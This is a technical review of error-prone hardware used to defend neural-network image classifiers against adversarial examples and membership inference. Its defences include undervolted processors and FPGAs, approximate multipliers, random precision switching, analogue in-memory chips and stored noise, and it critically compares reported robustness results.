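# Undervolting and other error-prone hardware as a defence against adversarial attacks and membership inference

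## Background: altered inputs, leaked training records and chips that make errors

Undervolting means running a chip below its normal supply voltage without slowing its clock. It saves power, but if the voltage drops far enough, some of the chip's arithmetic comes out wrong. Engineers usually treat these errors as the limit on how much power they can save. Since 2021, a few research groups have argued that the errors are useful in neural networks, because a network that makes small random errors while it runs is harder to fool with altered inputs and reveals less about its training data. Some of these groups get similar errors from approximate circuits, which designers deliberately simplify to make them smaller, faster or more energy-efficient, accepting that they will occasionally give a wrong result.

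### How a network reaches a decision

The networks in question are classifiers: they assign an input, such as a picture, to one of a fixed set of classes. Their basic unit is the neuron, and Armeniakos, Zervakis and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, give the standard formula for what neuron $j$ puts out:

$$y_j = \Phi\left(\sum_k x_k w_{kj} + b\right)$$

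A neuron multiplies each input $x_k$ by a weight $w_{kj}$, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a simple function $\Phi$ (usually one that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged). Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels on a set of example records. Inference means running the trained network on new inputs.

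Almost all of the computation in a neural network is multiplying and adding. Recent image networks need tens of billions of these operations, according to Armeniakos and colleagues, and Google's TPU chip has about 64,000 units for them. The fault rate is the share of arithmetic operations whose result is wrong. Even at a fault rate of one in a million, a network of that size produces tens of thousands of wrong results in a single run.

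The last layer yields one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the model's confidence. The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities. If a network gives a picture 0.55 for "stop sign" and 0.40 for "speed limit", the margin is 0.15. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) defines the decision boundary as the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie, so the margin there is zero. A large margin does not guarantee that the boundary is far away, because a small change to the picture can change the scores a lot.

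### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, within a set limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three measures in common use for the size of the alteration. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ. $L_2$ is the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker may alter every pixel as long as no value changes by more than the limit.

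*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the standard benchmark limits on changes to pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1: 8/255 in $L_\infty$ or 0.5 in $L_2$ for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 thumbnail pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 in $L_\infty$ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A change of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range. The two CIFAR-10 limits are not equivalent. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so an attacker who changes each of them by 8/255 moves the picture an $L_2$ distance of about 1.7, more than three times the $L_2$ limit. A model's robust accuracy, the share of adversarial examples it classifies correctly, is therefore hard to interpret unless the limit is also given. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs the model classifies correctly.

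A 3% change is enough because small changes to many inputs add up. A neuron with 3,072 inputs sums 3,072 products, and an attacker can nudge every input in the direction that raises its product. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, which is also a fair first guess at why networks tolerate random hardware errors. The attacker finds the right direction for each pixel by using the network's weights to calculate the gradient of the loss, the number that measures how wrong the output is. The gradient shows which way to move each pixel to increase the loss.

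Three attacks recur throughout the work on error-prone hardware. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it, repeats one step many times:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

Each step moves every pixel by a small amount $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss $L$, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the result back within the allowed limit. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and ended with nearly the same loss every time. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

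The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the model choose a wrong class. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that applies until the wrong class's score leads all others by a margin $\kappa$. Raising $\kappa$ gives an adversarial example that lies deeper inside the wrong class. Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and it succeeded on every image.

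HopSkipJump, from Chen and colleagues, needs only the predicted label, so it suits a black-box attacker, who can only send inputs and read outputs. The attacker starts from an input with the wrong label and uses binary search to move it toward the original picture until it sits on the boundary between the labels. The attacker then sends in a batch of slightly shifted copies and averages the shifts, reversing those that lose the wrong label, to approximate the gradient. The attacker uses this estimate to take a step, then repeats the process. PGD and Carlini-Wagner require a white-box attacker, who knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients.

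### Membership inference

The other attack, membership inference, uses a model's behaviour to work out whether a given record was in its training set. Records in the set are called members, and the rest are called non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that helps to set the dosage for a disease. Anyone who learns that a certain patient's record was used to train the model learns that the patient has the disease.

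The attack works because models often behave differently on the records they trained on, and a common reason is overfitting. An overfitted network has partly memorised its training records and classifies them with more confidence than new ones. Shokri and colleagues trained "shadow" models that imitate the target. Because they had chosen the shadow models' training records, they could train another model to tell outputs on members from outputs on non-members. Against models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack reached a median accuracy of 94% and 74% respectively, where guessing would give 50%. On hospital discharge data from Texas, its accuracy exceeded 70%.

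*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) describes an attack that needs less computation. The attacker sets one threshold and treats every record with higher confidence, or lower loss, as a member. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the success of LiRA, a stronger attack, is strongly related to the ratio of test loss to training loss. LiRA compares a record's confidence with the values expected from models trained with and without that record.

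Confidence is imperfect evidence of membership. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) points out that a model may give high confidence to an easy record that wasn't in its training set and low confidence to a hard one that was. An attack can also perform well on average even if many of the records it labels as members are not, so the paper gives most weight to how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members.

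### Why a chip with too little voltage makes errors

A digital chip works to a clock. At each tick, storage cells capture whatever value the circuits in front of them have produced, and the next calculation starts from there. A signal on its way to a storage cell passes through a chain of logic gates, and each gate needs a moment to switch. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, a study of undervolted graphics processors, give the usual approximation for the delay $t_d$, with the condition for correct operation beside it:

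$$t_d \propto \frac{V_{dd}}{(V_{dd}-V_{th})^{\alpha}}, \qquad t_d \le T_{clk} = \frac{1}{f_{clk}}$$

$V_{dd}$ is the supply voltage, $V_{th}$ the threshold voltage at which a transistor switches on, $\alpha$ a constant typically between 1 and 2, and $T_{clk}$ the time between two ticks of a clock with frequency $f_{clk}$. The condition has to hold on every path through the circuit. As the supply voltage falls towards the threshold, the denominator shrinks faster than the numerator, so the gates slow down.

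Some made-up but reasonable numbers show how abruptly errors appear. Suppose the nominal voltage (the one the manufacturer sets for normal operation) is 1.0 V, the threshold is 0.4 V, $\alpha$ = 1.5, and a path takes up 80% of the time between ticks. At 0.9 V the same path takes 95% of that time, and every result is still correct. At 0.8 V it takes 118%, so the tick comes before the result is ready and the storage cell captures a half-finished value.

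The reason to go down there at all is power:

$$P = A\,C\,V_{dd}^2 f_{clk} + I_{leak}V_{dd}$$

The first term is switching power, the product of activity $A$ (how often the gates switch), capacitance $C$, voltage squared and frequency. The second is leakage, the current $I_{leak}$ that flows whether or not anything switches. Lowering the voltage from 1.0 V to 0.9 V therefore cuts switching power by 19%, and lowering it from 1.0 V to 0.8 V cuts it by 36%. A slower clock would also save power and give the late signals time to arrive, but the chip would do less work per second. Undervolting keeps the clock speed the same but risks errors.

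In *SecureVolt*, Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (2023) repeated the same multiplications on an undervolted Intel processor. Some runs gave wrong results and others right ones, and the position of the wrong digits varied. They say the errors depend on the numbers being multiplied, which determine how long a path the signal must travel, and on the chip's temperature, which changes the delay. Of the two, only temperature can explain why two runs of the same multiplication differ. This randomness matters because an error that depended on the numbers alone would recur every time, and an attacker could learn it.

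### The claim for error-prone hardware

The same three researchers make the general argument in *Hardware Support for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh, 2024), a survey for the ISQED conference on electronic design. They argue that randomness in the hardware "moves the decision boundary of models unpredictably", which denies the attacker the precision that an adversarial example requires. They say it also makes the model's responses uncertain, which hinders membership inference. They cite their own SecureVolt for the first claim and VPP, a 2023 paper on undervolting that they wrote with a fourth colleague, for the second. VPP was the only computation-based defence of training data that their survey found.

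The argument about adversarial examples combines two effects. The first occurs while the attacker is making the example. PGD repeatedly queries the model for gradients and HopSkipJump for labels, and if the answers change between queries, the attacker's steps become erratic. SecureVolt makes the stronger claim that the gradient direction is very hard to estimate even for an attacker who knows both the model and the defence. The second effect occurs when the model classifies the finished example. An example that only just crosses the decision boundary, as a Carlini-Wagner example does when $\kappa$ is zero, may be classified correctly if the boundary has shifted slightly by then.

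Both effects have limits. An attacker can average many noisy answers to recover a usable gradient, which Omidi and colleagues acknowledge is a limit of random defences in general. A shift that corrects the classification of an adversarial example can also push an unaltered input with a thin margin into the wrong class. For privacy, if the errors lower the model's confidence on members and non-members by the same amount, an attacker can still detect the difference between them.

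### Who attacks, what the attacker knows, what the defender gives up

Any defence of this kind has to answer those three questions, and results that leave one of them open are hard to use.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by whether they aim to disrupt a service, make it give wrong answers, or extract private information. Adversarial examples serve the second goal and membership inference the third, so evidence that a defence stops one is not evidence that it stops the other. Attackers also differ in their access to the model. Some can only send it queries, and NIST reports that recent attacks of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate an attack takes about half a minute per picture, and a defence that doubled the number of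 queries would add only another half minute.

NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, and its definition includes adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Error-prone hardware creates two versions of the model. The exact model is the trained network run without hardware errors, and the faulty model is the same network run with them. An attacker who computes gradients on the exact model and then tries the result on the faulty one has every weight but has not attacked the defence itself. Two papers can therefore both report "white-box" results and mean different things. NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that looked good against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones.

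Defending a model lowers its clean accuracy. The natural baseline for comparison is adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training data. At the 8/255 limit, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. Bunzel matched 96 of the 98 defended models in that category with undefended networks of the same or a similar design, and the defended models' clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on average. Adversarial training is also slow and expensive, whereas undervolting can avoid retraining and lower the power bill. That is an advantage if undervolting's loss of clean accuracy and gain in robust accuracy compare well with those figures.

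## Choosing where the errors come from

Besides lowering the voltage, a designer can introduce errors by building multipliers that give wrong answers, switching between number formats, keeping the weights in imperfect analogue memory, or deliberately adding random numbers. For security, these options differ mainly in whether the error varies between chips or between runs. If the same input always meets the same error on every chip, the faulty model is just another fixed network, and anyone with access to it can attack it like any other. If each chip has its own pattern of errors, an attacker who practises on a second copy is working with a slightly inaccurate version of the target, but an attacker who can query the target itself avoids this problem. If the error changes on every run, the same input can give different outputs, and the attacker usually has to average over them.

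### A multiplier that is wrong by design

*Defensive Approximation* (Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues, 2020; presented at ASPLOS 2021) proposed using approximate circuits in floating-point multipliers to defend against adversarial examples. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a mantissa that holds its digits. To multiply two of them, a chip adds the exponents, multiplies the mantissas and rounds the result. Multiplying the mantissas uses 81% of the multiplier's power, and an error in the exponent can severely reduce a network's accuracy, so the design keeps the exponents exact and simplifies the mantissa multiplication.

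They used an array multiplier, which does long multiplication in binary. AND gates multiply one number by each bit of the other, and a grid of small circuits called full adders sums the resulting rows. A full adder takes two bits, $A$ and $B$, and a carry $C_{in}$, and puts out a sum bit and a new carry:

$$2\,C_{out} + Sum = A + B + C_{in}$$

The approximate adder, a published design called AMA5, sets $Sum = B$ and $C_{out} = A$. It contains no logic, only two buffers that pass $A$ and $B$ along. Its output is therefore worth $2A + B$, and its error is

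$$(2A + B) - (A + B + C_{in}) = A - C_{in}$$

The adder is right when $A$ equals the incoming carry, which holds for four of the eight possible inputs. Otherwise its result is one unit of its column too high or too low. Whether an adder errs depends on the bits that reach it, and those bits depend only on the two numbers being multiplied, so the circuit is deterministic.

Across 100 million random multiplications of numbers between −1 and 1, the product was too large in magnitude 96% of the time, and larger numbers produced larger errors. The average relative error was 0.33. The fault rate is thus at least 96%, far higher than that of an undervolted chip, which makes only occasional errors.

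A network can probably tolerate these errors because most of them change the products in the same direction. If every product grew by the same third, the scores would grow too, and the ranking of the classes would barely change. Guesmi and colleagues found that the larger scores also raise the margin. On 1,000 handwritten digits, fewer than 20% had a margin above 0.8 on the exact model, compared with 74.5% on the faulty one. They believe the larger margin explains the robustness, since an attacker must add more noise to overcome it. This is doubtful, because multiplying all the scores by a constant widens the margin without moving the decision boundary.

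### What the attacks on it showed

Guesmi and colleagues emulated the multiplier in software in two small networks, the five-layer LeNet-5 on MNIST (70,000 handwritten digits) and the eight-layer AlexNet on CIFAR-10, without retraining either. They tested eight attacks, including PGD, Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump. In the main experiment, the attacker had all the weights but did not know about the approximate hardware, so they made adversarial examples on the exact model and tried them on the faulty one. Every example fooled the exact model. Depending on the attack, 1% (Carlini-Wagner) to 28% (PGD) of them also fooled the faulty model on MNIST, and 12% (HopSkipJump) to 38% (FGSM, a single-step relative of PGD) did on CIFAR-10. In a black-box version, where the attacker first trained a substitute network on the faulty model's outputs, success on MNIST ranged from 0% to 27%.

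Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump transferred worst on both datasets, which fits the idea that slightly shifting the boundary undoes an example that barely crosses it. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepFool also looks for the smallest change, yet it transferred at 17% and 35%. Still, *DNNShield* (2022), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, reports that approximation with a fixed error rate copes with low-confidence examples but not with those an attacker has pushed deep into the wrong class.

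Only the white-box test attacked the faulty model itself, and it was small. Emulation was so slow that one adversarial example took five to six days, so Guesmi and colleagues ran only Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool on a limited number of digits. Both attacks needed larger changes than on the exact model, by an average $L_2$ distance of 1.23 for Carlini-Wagner and 5.12 for DeepFool. They did not run HopSkipJump, which needs no gradient, directly against the faulty model. The slowness came from the emulation and is not part of the defence, so an attacker who had the real chip could query it at full speed.

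Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 97.93% to 97.67% on the digits and from 81% to 80% on CIFAR-10. In a circuit simulation, the approximate multiplier used 48.7% of the energy of an exact one and took 29% of the time. These figures cover the multiplier alone, and a whole chip also uses energy for memory. Guesmi and colleagues say that the design saves area but give no percentage. Armeniakos and colleagues credit it with a 67% area reduction, which matches the original paper's figure for delay.

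The same comparison included an exact multiplier for BFloat16, a shorter 16-bit number format. It used 40% of the energy with no loss of accuracy, which makes it the better option for anyone who only wants to save energy. But it didn't make the network any more robust, so the reason to choose the approximate 32-bit multiplier is security.

### Why a fixed error is a weak defence

Guesmi, Alouani and colleagues (2022), in *Defending with Errors*, combined the two ideas into an approximate BFloat16 multiplier, which used 19% of the energy of an exact 32-bit one. They also tested on the larger ImageNet dataset, using VGG-11, an eleven-layer network. When they approximated every layer, the network misclassified about 27% of the images that the exact model had classified correctly. Most of this loss came from approximating the first layer. When they kept that layer exact, accuracy fell only from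 76.3% to 73%.

Their new white-box results look spectacular. At a limit of 0.06 in $L_\infty$, about 15/255, accuracy under PGD reached 90% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison manages 75.28% at roughly half that limit. (The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Guesmi and colleagues attacked only images that the exact model classified correctly.)

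The model probably looked robust only because the attacks failed. On the digits, accuracy under PGD was still 85% at a limit of 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey square. A fixed classifier gives that square one label, which would be right for about a tenth of the digits, but PGD did not find this attack. Accuracy was also higher under 40-step PGD than under the single-step attack (85% against 80% on the digits, and 90% against 80% on CIFAR-10), although more steps should make an attack stronger. Guesmi and colleagues explain that, for the images that stayed correct at every limit, the gradient had shrunk almost to zero, so PGD had no direction to follow.

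They also concede that the error is always the same for a given input, so adaptive attacks should be possible. The attacker would replace the jagged multiplier with a smooth approximation and take gradients through that. One simple version would run each picture forward through the real circuit, to get the right scores, and then compute the gradient as if the multiplication were exact. Both papers criticise quantisation, the rounding of a network's numbers to fewer bits, because it leaves a deterministic network that an attacker can reverse engineer. The same objection applies to their own multiplier. As a remedy, they suggest adding an error that changes from run to run.

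### Other circuits, other attacks

Siddique and Hoque (2021), in *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, tested eight approximate 8-bit multipliers from a public library on LeNet-5 and seven on AlexNet, using ten attacks at strengths from 0.05 to 2. They generated the adversarial examples on an exact model, the setting where Guesmi and colleagues had found the clearest benefit.

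Approximation made little difference on AlexNet with CIFAR-10 and mostly did harm on LeNet-5. Under PGD with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.2, the exact LeNet-5 classified 59% of the digits correctly, as did the best approximate network, while the worst classified 24% correctly. At a limit of 0.05, the exact network lost 1 percentage point of accuracy and one of the approximate networks lost 23.

Their headline result comes from an attack that only reduces the picture's contrast. At a limit of 1.5, it lowered the exact network's accuracy by 0.06% and an approximate network's by 53%. But in their full results, only one of the eight circuits fell that sharply, to 45%, while the other seven lost at most three points at the same setting. The 53% drop also seems to be measured from the exact network's 98% accuracy, although the circuit that fell to 45% had started at 93%.

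Another circuit made two networks more robust than their exact versions against PGD but less robust against the contrast attack. Siddique and Hoque also report that examples made on an exact AlexNet cut the accuracy of an approximate LeNet-5 from 98% to 9%, while examples made on an exact LeNet-5 cut it only to 97%. This is odd, because the attacker who knew less about the target did much better, and they offer no mechanism for it.

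The original transfer figures still stand, because Siddique and Hoque did not test the AMA5 multiplier. They report average errors of 1.12% and 1.54% for two of their circuits, while Guesmi and colleagues' multiplier averages 8% on a similar scale. The size of the error may well matter, since all eight attacks transferred somewhat better when Guesmi and colleagues tried a milder multiplier of their own. But Siddique and Hoque do refute the general claim that approximate multipliers provide protection. A designer who picks one to save energy may end up with a network that is easier to fool than the exact one.

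### Switching precision at random

Siddique and Hoque found that quantisation to 8 bits raised LeNet-5's accuracy under PGD by 58 points at a perturbation limit of 0.2. But quantisation is a fixed error, and the benefit depends on the attacker not also quantising the model. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *2-in-1 Accelerator*, found that robust accuracy falls when the attack and the defence use the same low precision. Adversarial examples made at one precision often fail at another, so Fu and colleagues proposed changing the precision at random.

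For each input, the chip picks a precision between 4 and 16 bits, rounds all the weights and intermediate results to it, and runs the network. To keep accuracy steady across precisions, Fu and colleagues train the network from scratch. Each training step picks a random precision, makes adversarial examples at that precision and updates the weights on them. The network also keeps separate normalisation statistics for each precision. The method therefore requires all the computation of adversarial training, which a drop-in multiplier avoids.

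They compared it with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer network and the standard perturbation limit of 8/255. Robust accuracy under PGD rose from 51.17% to 65.15%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 82%. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy rose less, from 47.18% to 54.56%. On ImageNet, at 4/255, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 32.77% to 42.88%, and clean accuracy from 60.21% to 64.58%.

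Fu and colleagues also built an adaptive attack, which averages the network's output over all the precisions before computing the gradient. It reduced robust accuracy from 65.15% to 60.14%, which is still 9 points above ordinary adversarial training. This is far better evidence than anything available for approximate multipliers. However, the defence has little randomness. If the chip uses every whole number of bits from 4 to 16, it has only thirteen possible networks, and a white-box attacker can run all of them.

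Switching between precisions needs multipliers that work efficiently at many precisions, and Fu and colleagues designed one. In simulation it delivered 1.15 to 4.59 times the throughput of two earlier variable-precision chips and 1.25 to 7.58 times their energy efficiency. Since low precision uses less energy, the operator can also restrict the range to 4–8 bits when the battery runs low, though this reduces robustness.

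### Analogue memory

An analogue memory array does its arithmetic with currents. The memory holds each weight as the conductance of a tiny device (how easily current flows through it), and the inputs arrive as voltages. The current through each device is voltage times conductance, and the currents in a column add up on a shared wire:

$$I_j = \sum_i V_i G_{ij}$$

The chip computes the weighted sum that a neuron needs as an output current, without moving the weights out of memory. But the wires have resistance, and a device's conductance shifts with the voltage across it, so the current is slightly wrong.

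Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) simulated three such arrays in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, with average output errors of 7%, 14% and 26%. On the least accurate array, clean accuracy fell from 92.44% to 88.34% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.42% to 55.48% on CIFAR-100. That array also weakened attacks by an adversary who knew the weights but assumed exact arithmetic. Against PGD with perturbations of up to 1/255, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 35.34 points higher than that of exact hardware. The standard limit is 8/255, and beyond 2/255 the arrays no longer recovered any accuracy. The most accurate array gave almost no protection against PGD.

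The errors Roy and colleagues simulate come from resistances and are a function of the input voltages and the stored weights, so they are fixed, like those of the approximate multiplier. They found that an attacker can get around the protection by running the forward pass on the array and calculating the gradient as if the arithmetic were exact. How well this works depends on how closely the attacker's array resembles the target.

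Real devices add their own randomness. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) reports the first test of adversarial robustness on a physical analog in-memory chip, an IBM design that stores weights in phase-change memory. The chip has two main kinds of random error. Programming noise is the small error in conductance when the chip writes a weight, and it stays the same until the weight is rewritten. Read noise changes on every run. The chip classified 84.31% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, about 4 points below the exact model. PGD and two attacks that don't use gradients succeeded less often on the chip than on any of the digital versions. The attacker had made the adversarial examples on a software model of the chip.

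Lammie and colleagues then used the software model to isolate each kind of noise, scaled so that each reduced clean accuracy by the same 5%. PGD's success depended on the size of the noise and whether it depended on the input, but not on whether the noise stayed fixed or changed on every run. Input-independent noise added to the outputs protected better than noise in the weights. This casts doubt on the idea that fresh randomness is what protects a network. However, the comparison covers only one attack, and the results for fixed and changing noise might well differ if an attacker averaged over many runs. In a further test, the attacker had full access to the chip and reconstructed its weights by probing each layer's inputs and outputs. The attacks still worked, though less well than on exact hardware.

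Defenders have trouble with this noise too, because analogue imperfections differ from one device to the next and drift with temperature, as Klein (2025) notes in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, a Heidelberg doctoral thesis. Training a network with simulated noise was the most effective way to make it tolerate such errors, but only when the noise in training matched the noise in use. Klein also describes light-based hardware that turns fluctuations into a controllable source of randomness, but uses it to estimate how uncertain a prediction is, not to resist attacks. Most engineers in the field want to remove the errors, and Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, review several ways to do so, including error-correcting codes and splitting each number across several devices.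 If those efforts succeed, the protection is likely to shrink with the errors, as it did on Roy and colleagues' most accurate array.

### Adding noise on purpose

Ganesan, Karyofyllis and colleagues (2023), in *DINAR*, choose the noise themselves, so they do not need to characterise the hardware. They mainly target differentially private training, which adds random noise during training so that the model reveals little about any single record. They also apply the design to adversarial examples.

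A circuit that generates random numbers from a bell curve is large, and the time it takes can reveal the size of the number. DINAR instead computes a long list of noise values in advance and stores it next to the weights in ordinary memory, where one megabyte holds more than half a million values. While the network runs, a small random number generator picks addresses in that list.

In a simulated training chip, DINAR added 0.4% to the area and 0.2% to the energy. Generating the noise on the chip added 9.38% and 8.15%, so DINAR's reported overheads are 23 times smaller in area and 40 times smaller in energy. The energy advantage applies mostly to training. When defending inference against adversarial examples, the chip needs noise before only one layer and can switch the generator off the rest of the time. On-chip generation then adds 0.2% to the energy on average, and DINAR adds less than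 0.1%. The area overheads still differ, at 8.05% for on-chip generation and 0.26% for DINAR.

The defence is an existing method, Weight Covariance Alignment, which adds noise before the last layer and trains the weights to suit it, so it also requires retraining. Ganesan and colleagues tested three networks against PGD and its single-step variant at 8/255. Clean accuracy stayed within 1% of the undefended networks, and robust accuracy was higher than with random precision switching. They did not report an attack that averages over the noise, although Fu and colleagues had tried one on their own defence. A list of 128 noise vectors was enough, and shorter lists reduced both clean and robust accuracy.

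A known noise distribution helps both the attacker and the defender. A white-box attacker can sample from it without access to the chip. The defender can work out how the network should behave under the noise, which is the starting point for certified guarantees. With undervolting, by contrast, the operator has to measure the distribution, which shifts with the chip's temperature.

| Source of errors | Does the error change? | New hardware | Is the noise distribution known? |
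|---|---|---|---|
| Undervolting | Partly: it depends on the numbers multiplied, but can differ between runs | None, if the chip allows voltage control | Not in advance; the operator has to measure it |
| Approximate multiplier (Guesmi and colleagues) | No: the same input gives the same error on every chip | New multipliers | There is no noise, only a fixed function that anyone with the design can compute |
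| Random precision (Fu and colleagues) | Yes, on each run, but from a short list | Multipliers with adjustable precision | Yes, the designer sets it |
| Analogue memory (Roy and colleagues; Lammie and colleagues) | Resistance errors are fixed for an input, programming noise for a chip; read noise is new on each run | An analogue memory chip | Only by measurement, and it drifts |
| Stored noise (Ganesan and colleagues) | Yes, on each run | A random number generator and a small change to the memory controller | Yes, the designer chooses it |

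## Finding a voltage at which the chip makes usable errors

Undervolting needs no new circuits, but no data sheet lists the voltage to use. The operator has to find one at which errors are common enough to disrupt attacks but rare enough to leave clean accuracy mostly intact. The errors also have to be confined to arithmetic, because a wrong memory address or control signal can crash the machine. Researchers have searched for such a voltage on an Intel processor, two models of programmable chip and a graphics card, with very different results.

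### The procedure

*Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues, 2021) divides a chip's voltages into three regions. In the safe region the chip makes no errors, in the critical region it makes occasional errors but keeps running, and in the crash region it stops working. To find the borders, the operator lowers the voltage in small steps while the chip is under load. At each step the chip repeats a computation with a known answer, and the operator records how many results are wrong and which bits are affected. The sweep ends when the machine freezes.

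In *Minefield*, Kogler, Gruss and Schwarz automated the search for voltages at which Intel processors make errors, to help stop attackers who undervolt a chip to corrupt protected code. Their program runs an instruction a million times on random inputs at a stable voltage, runs it again on the same inputs at a reduced voltage, and compares the outputs bit by bit. It then repeats the test at other voltages and clock frequencies.

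The measured border of the safe region depends on how many operations are tested. After a million correct multiplications, the usual 95% upper bound on the fault rate is still three in a million, which is far too high for a large network to run without errors. The border also depends on what counts as an error. *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs* (Salami, Onural and colleagues, 2020) puts it where a network's accuracy starts to fall, so its safe region may include voltages at which some products are already wrong.

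### An Intel processor

In SecureVolt, Islam and colleagues tested an Intel i7-5557U with its clock fixed at 2.2 GHz. They lowered the core voltage in steps of about 1 mV and repeated the same multiplications at each step. Multiplication errors appeared between 103 and 145 mV below the base voltage. Additions, subtractions, shifts and bitwise operations produced no errors, because their circuits are simpler and their signals arrive sooner.

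Within the critical region the fault rate climbs very fast. At 107 mV below the base voltage, the processor needed a billion multiplications to produce one error. At 109 mV it needed ten million, at 112 mV a million and at 115 mV only 100,000. Eight millivolts thus raised the fault rate 10,000-fold, or about threefold per millivolt. Omidi and colleagues give an approximate formula for this:

$$P_{fault} \approx e^{-\beta(V_{dd}-V_{min})}$$

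Here $\beta$ is a constant that depends on the hardware, about 1.15 per millivolt based on SecureVolt's figures. The formula is useful only for the slope, because it predicts that every result is wrong at $V_{min}$, even though Omidi and colleagues define $V_{min}$ as the minimum stable voltage.

The fault rate changes so steeply with voltage that there is little room for adjustment. In SecureVolt's simulations, most networks resisted attacks best at a fault rate of about one in 100,000. This processor reaches that rate at 115 mV below its base voltage, and raising the voltage by just 3 mV cuts the rate tenfold.

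The fault rate also does not measure how large the errors are. SecureVolt lists three wrong answers to the same multiplication, which differ from the correct one in six, six and five of their 64 bits. One is more than three times the correct value, and the other two are off by less than one part in ten million.

Islam and colleagues counted errors in each bit at 130 mV below the base voltage and a chip temperature of 49 °C. They found none in the sign bit or the lowest eight bits, which they attribute to short signal paths. They acknowledge that undervolting therefore cannot protect models that compute on values close to zero.

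Other tests found that instructions besides multiplication can fail. *SUIT* (Juffinger, Kalinin and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a ranking from Kogler and colleagues' tests, which counts the combinations of processor core, clock frequency and voltage at which each instruction failed. Integer multiplication ranks first with 79, followed by a group of vector instructions that compute bitwise OR, with 47, and an encryption instruction, with 40. Vector AND and XOR also failed, so the scalar versions that SecureVolt presumably tested don't represent all bitwise operations.

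The list does not include floating-point multiplication. SecureVolt's published examples are also integer multiplications, but a processor running a network with ordinary 32-bit weights mostly multiplies floating-point numbers. Islam and colleagues did not run a network on the undervolted processor, so their measurements do not show whether these errors would occur when it runs one.

An operator also needs a gap between the voltage at which multiplication starts to fail and the voltage at which everything else does. Juffinger and colleagues found an average gap of 70 mV across six processors that had one, with a standard deviation of 44 mV and a maximum of 150 mV. Intel's sixth-generation processors showed no gap, which makes them poor candidates for this defence.

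### One board, two critical regions

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can configure, so researchers can build a network accelerator without manufacturing a chip. Majumdar and colleagues used the ZCU104, a Xilinx board that combines an FPGA with ordinary processor cores on one chip. So did Islam, Omidi and colleagues in *VPP*, the paper that uses undervolting to defend against membership inference. Both groups ran the same accelerator design, used the same model of external voltage controller and lowered the voltage on the same supply line, or rail, which is nominally about 0.85 V.

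Majumdar and colleagues place the critical region between 0.660 and 0.648 V, a width of 12 mV, while VPP places it between 0.702 and 0.637 V, a width of 65 mV. The controller moves in 4 mV steps, so Majumdar's group had three or four settings to choose from and VPP's had about sixteen.

Differences between individual chips probably explain part of the disagreement between the two ZCU104 studies. Salami and colleagues tested three identical samples of a related board, the ZCU102, and found that the lowest safe voltage varied by 31 mV and the crash voltage by 18 mV. The ZCU104 studies differ by 11 mV on where the crash region starts, which is within that variation, but by 42 mV on where errors start, which exceeds it. Unlike the crash voltage, the voltage at which errors start depends on how long and strict the test is.

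Majumdar and colleagues could not use the critical region. The multipliers could have kept running there with occasional errors, but the program that schedules the accelerator's work crashed frequently. That program runs on the board's processor cores, and the team attributes the crashes to the shared rail, which feeds both the processor and the programmable logic.

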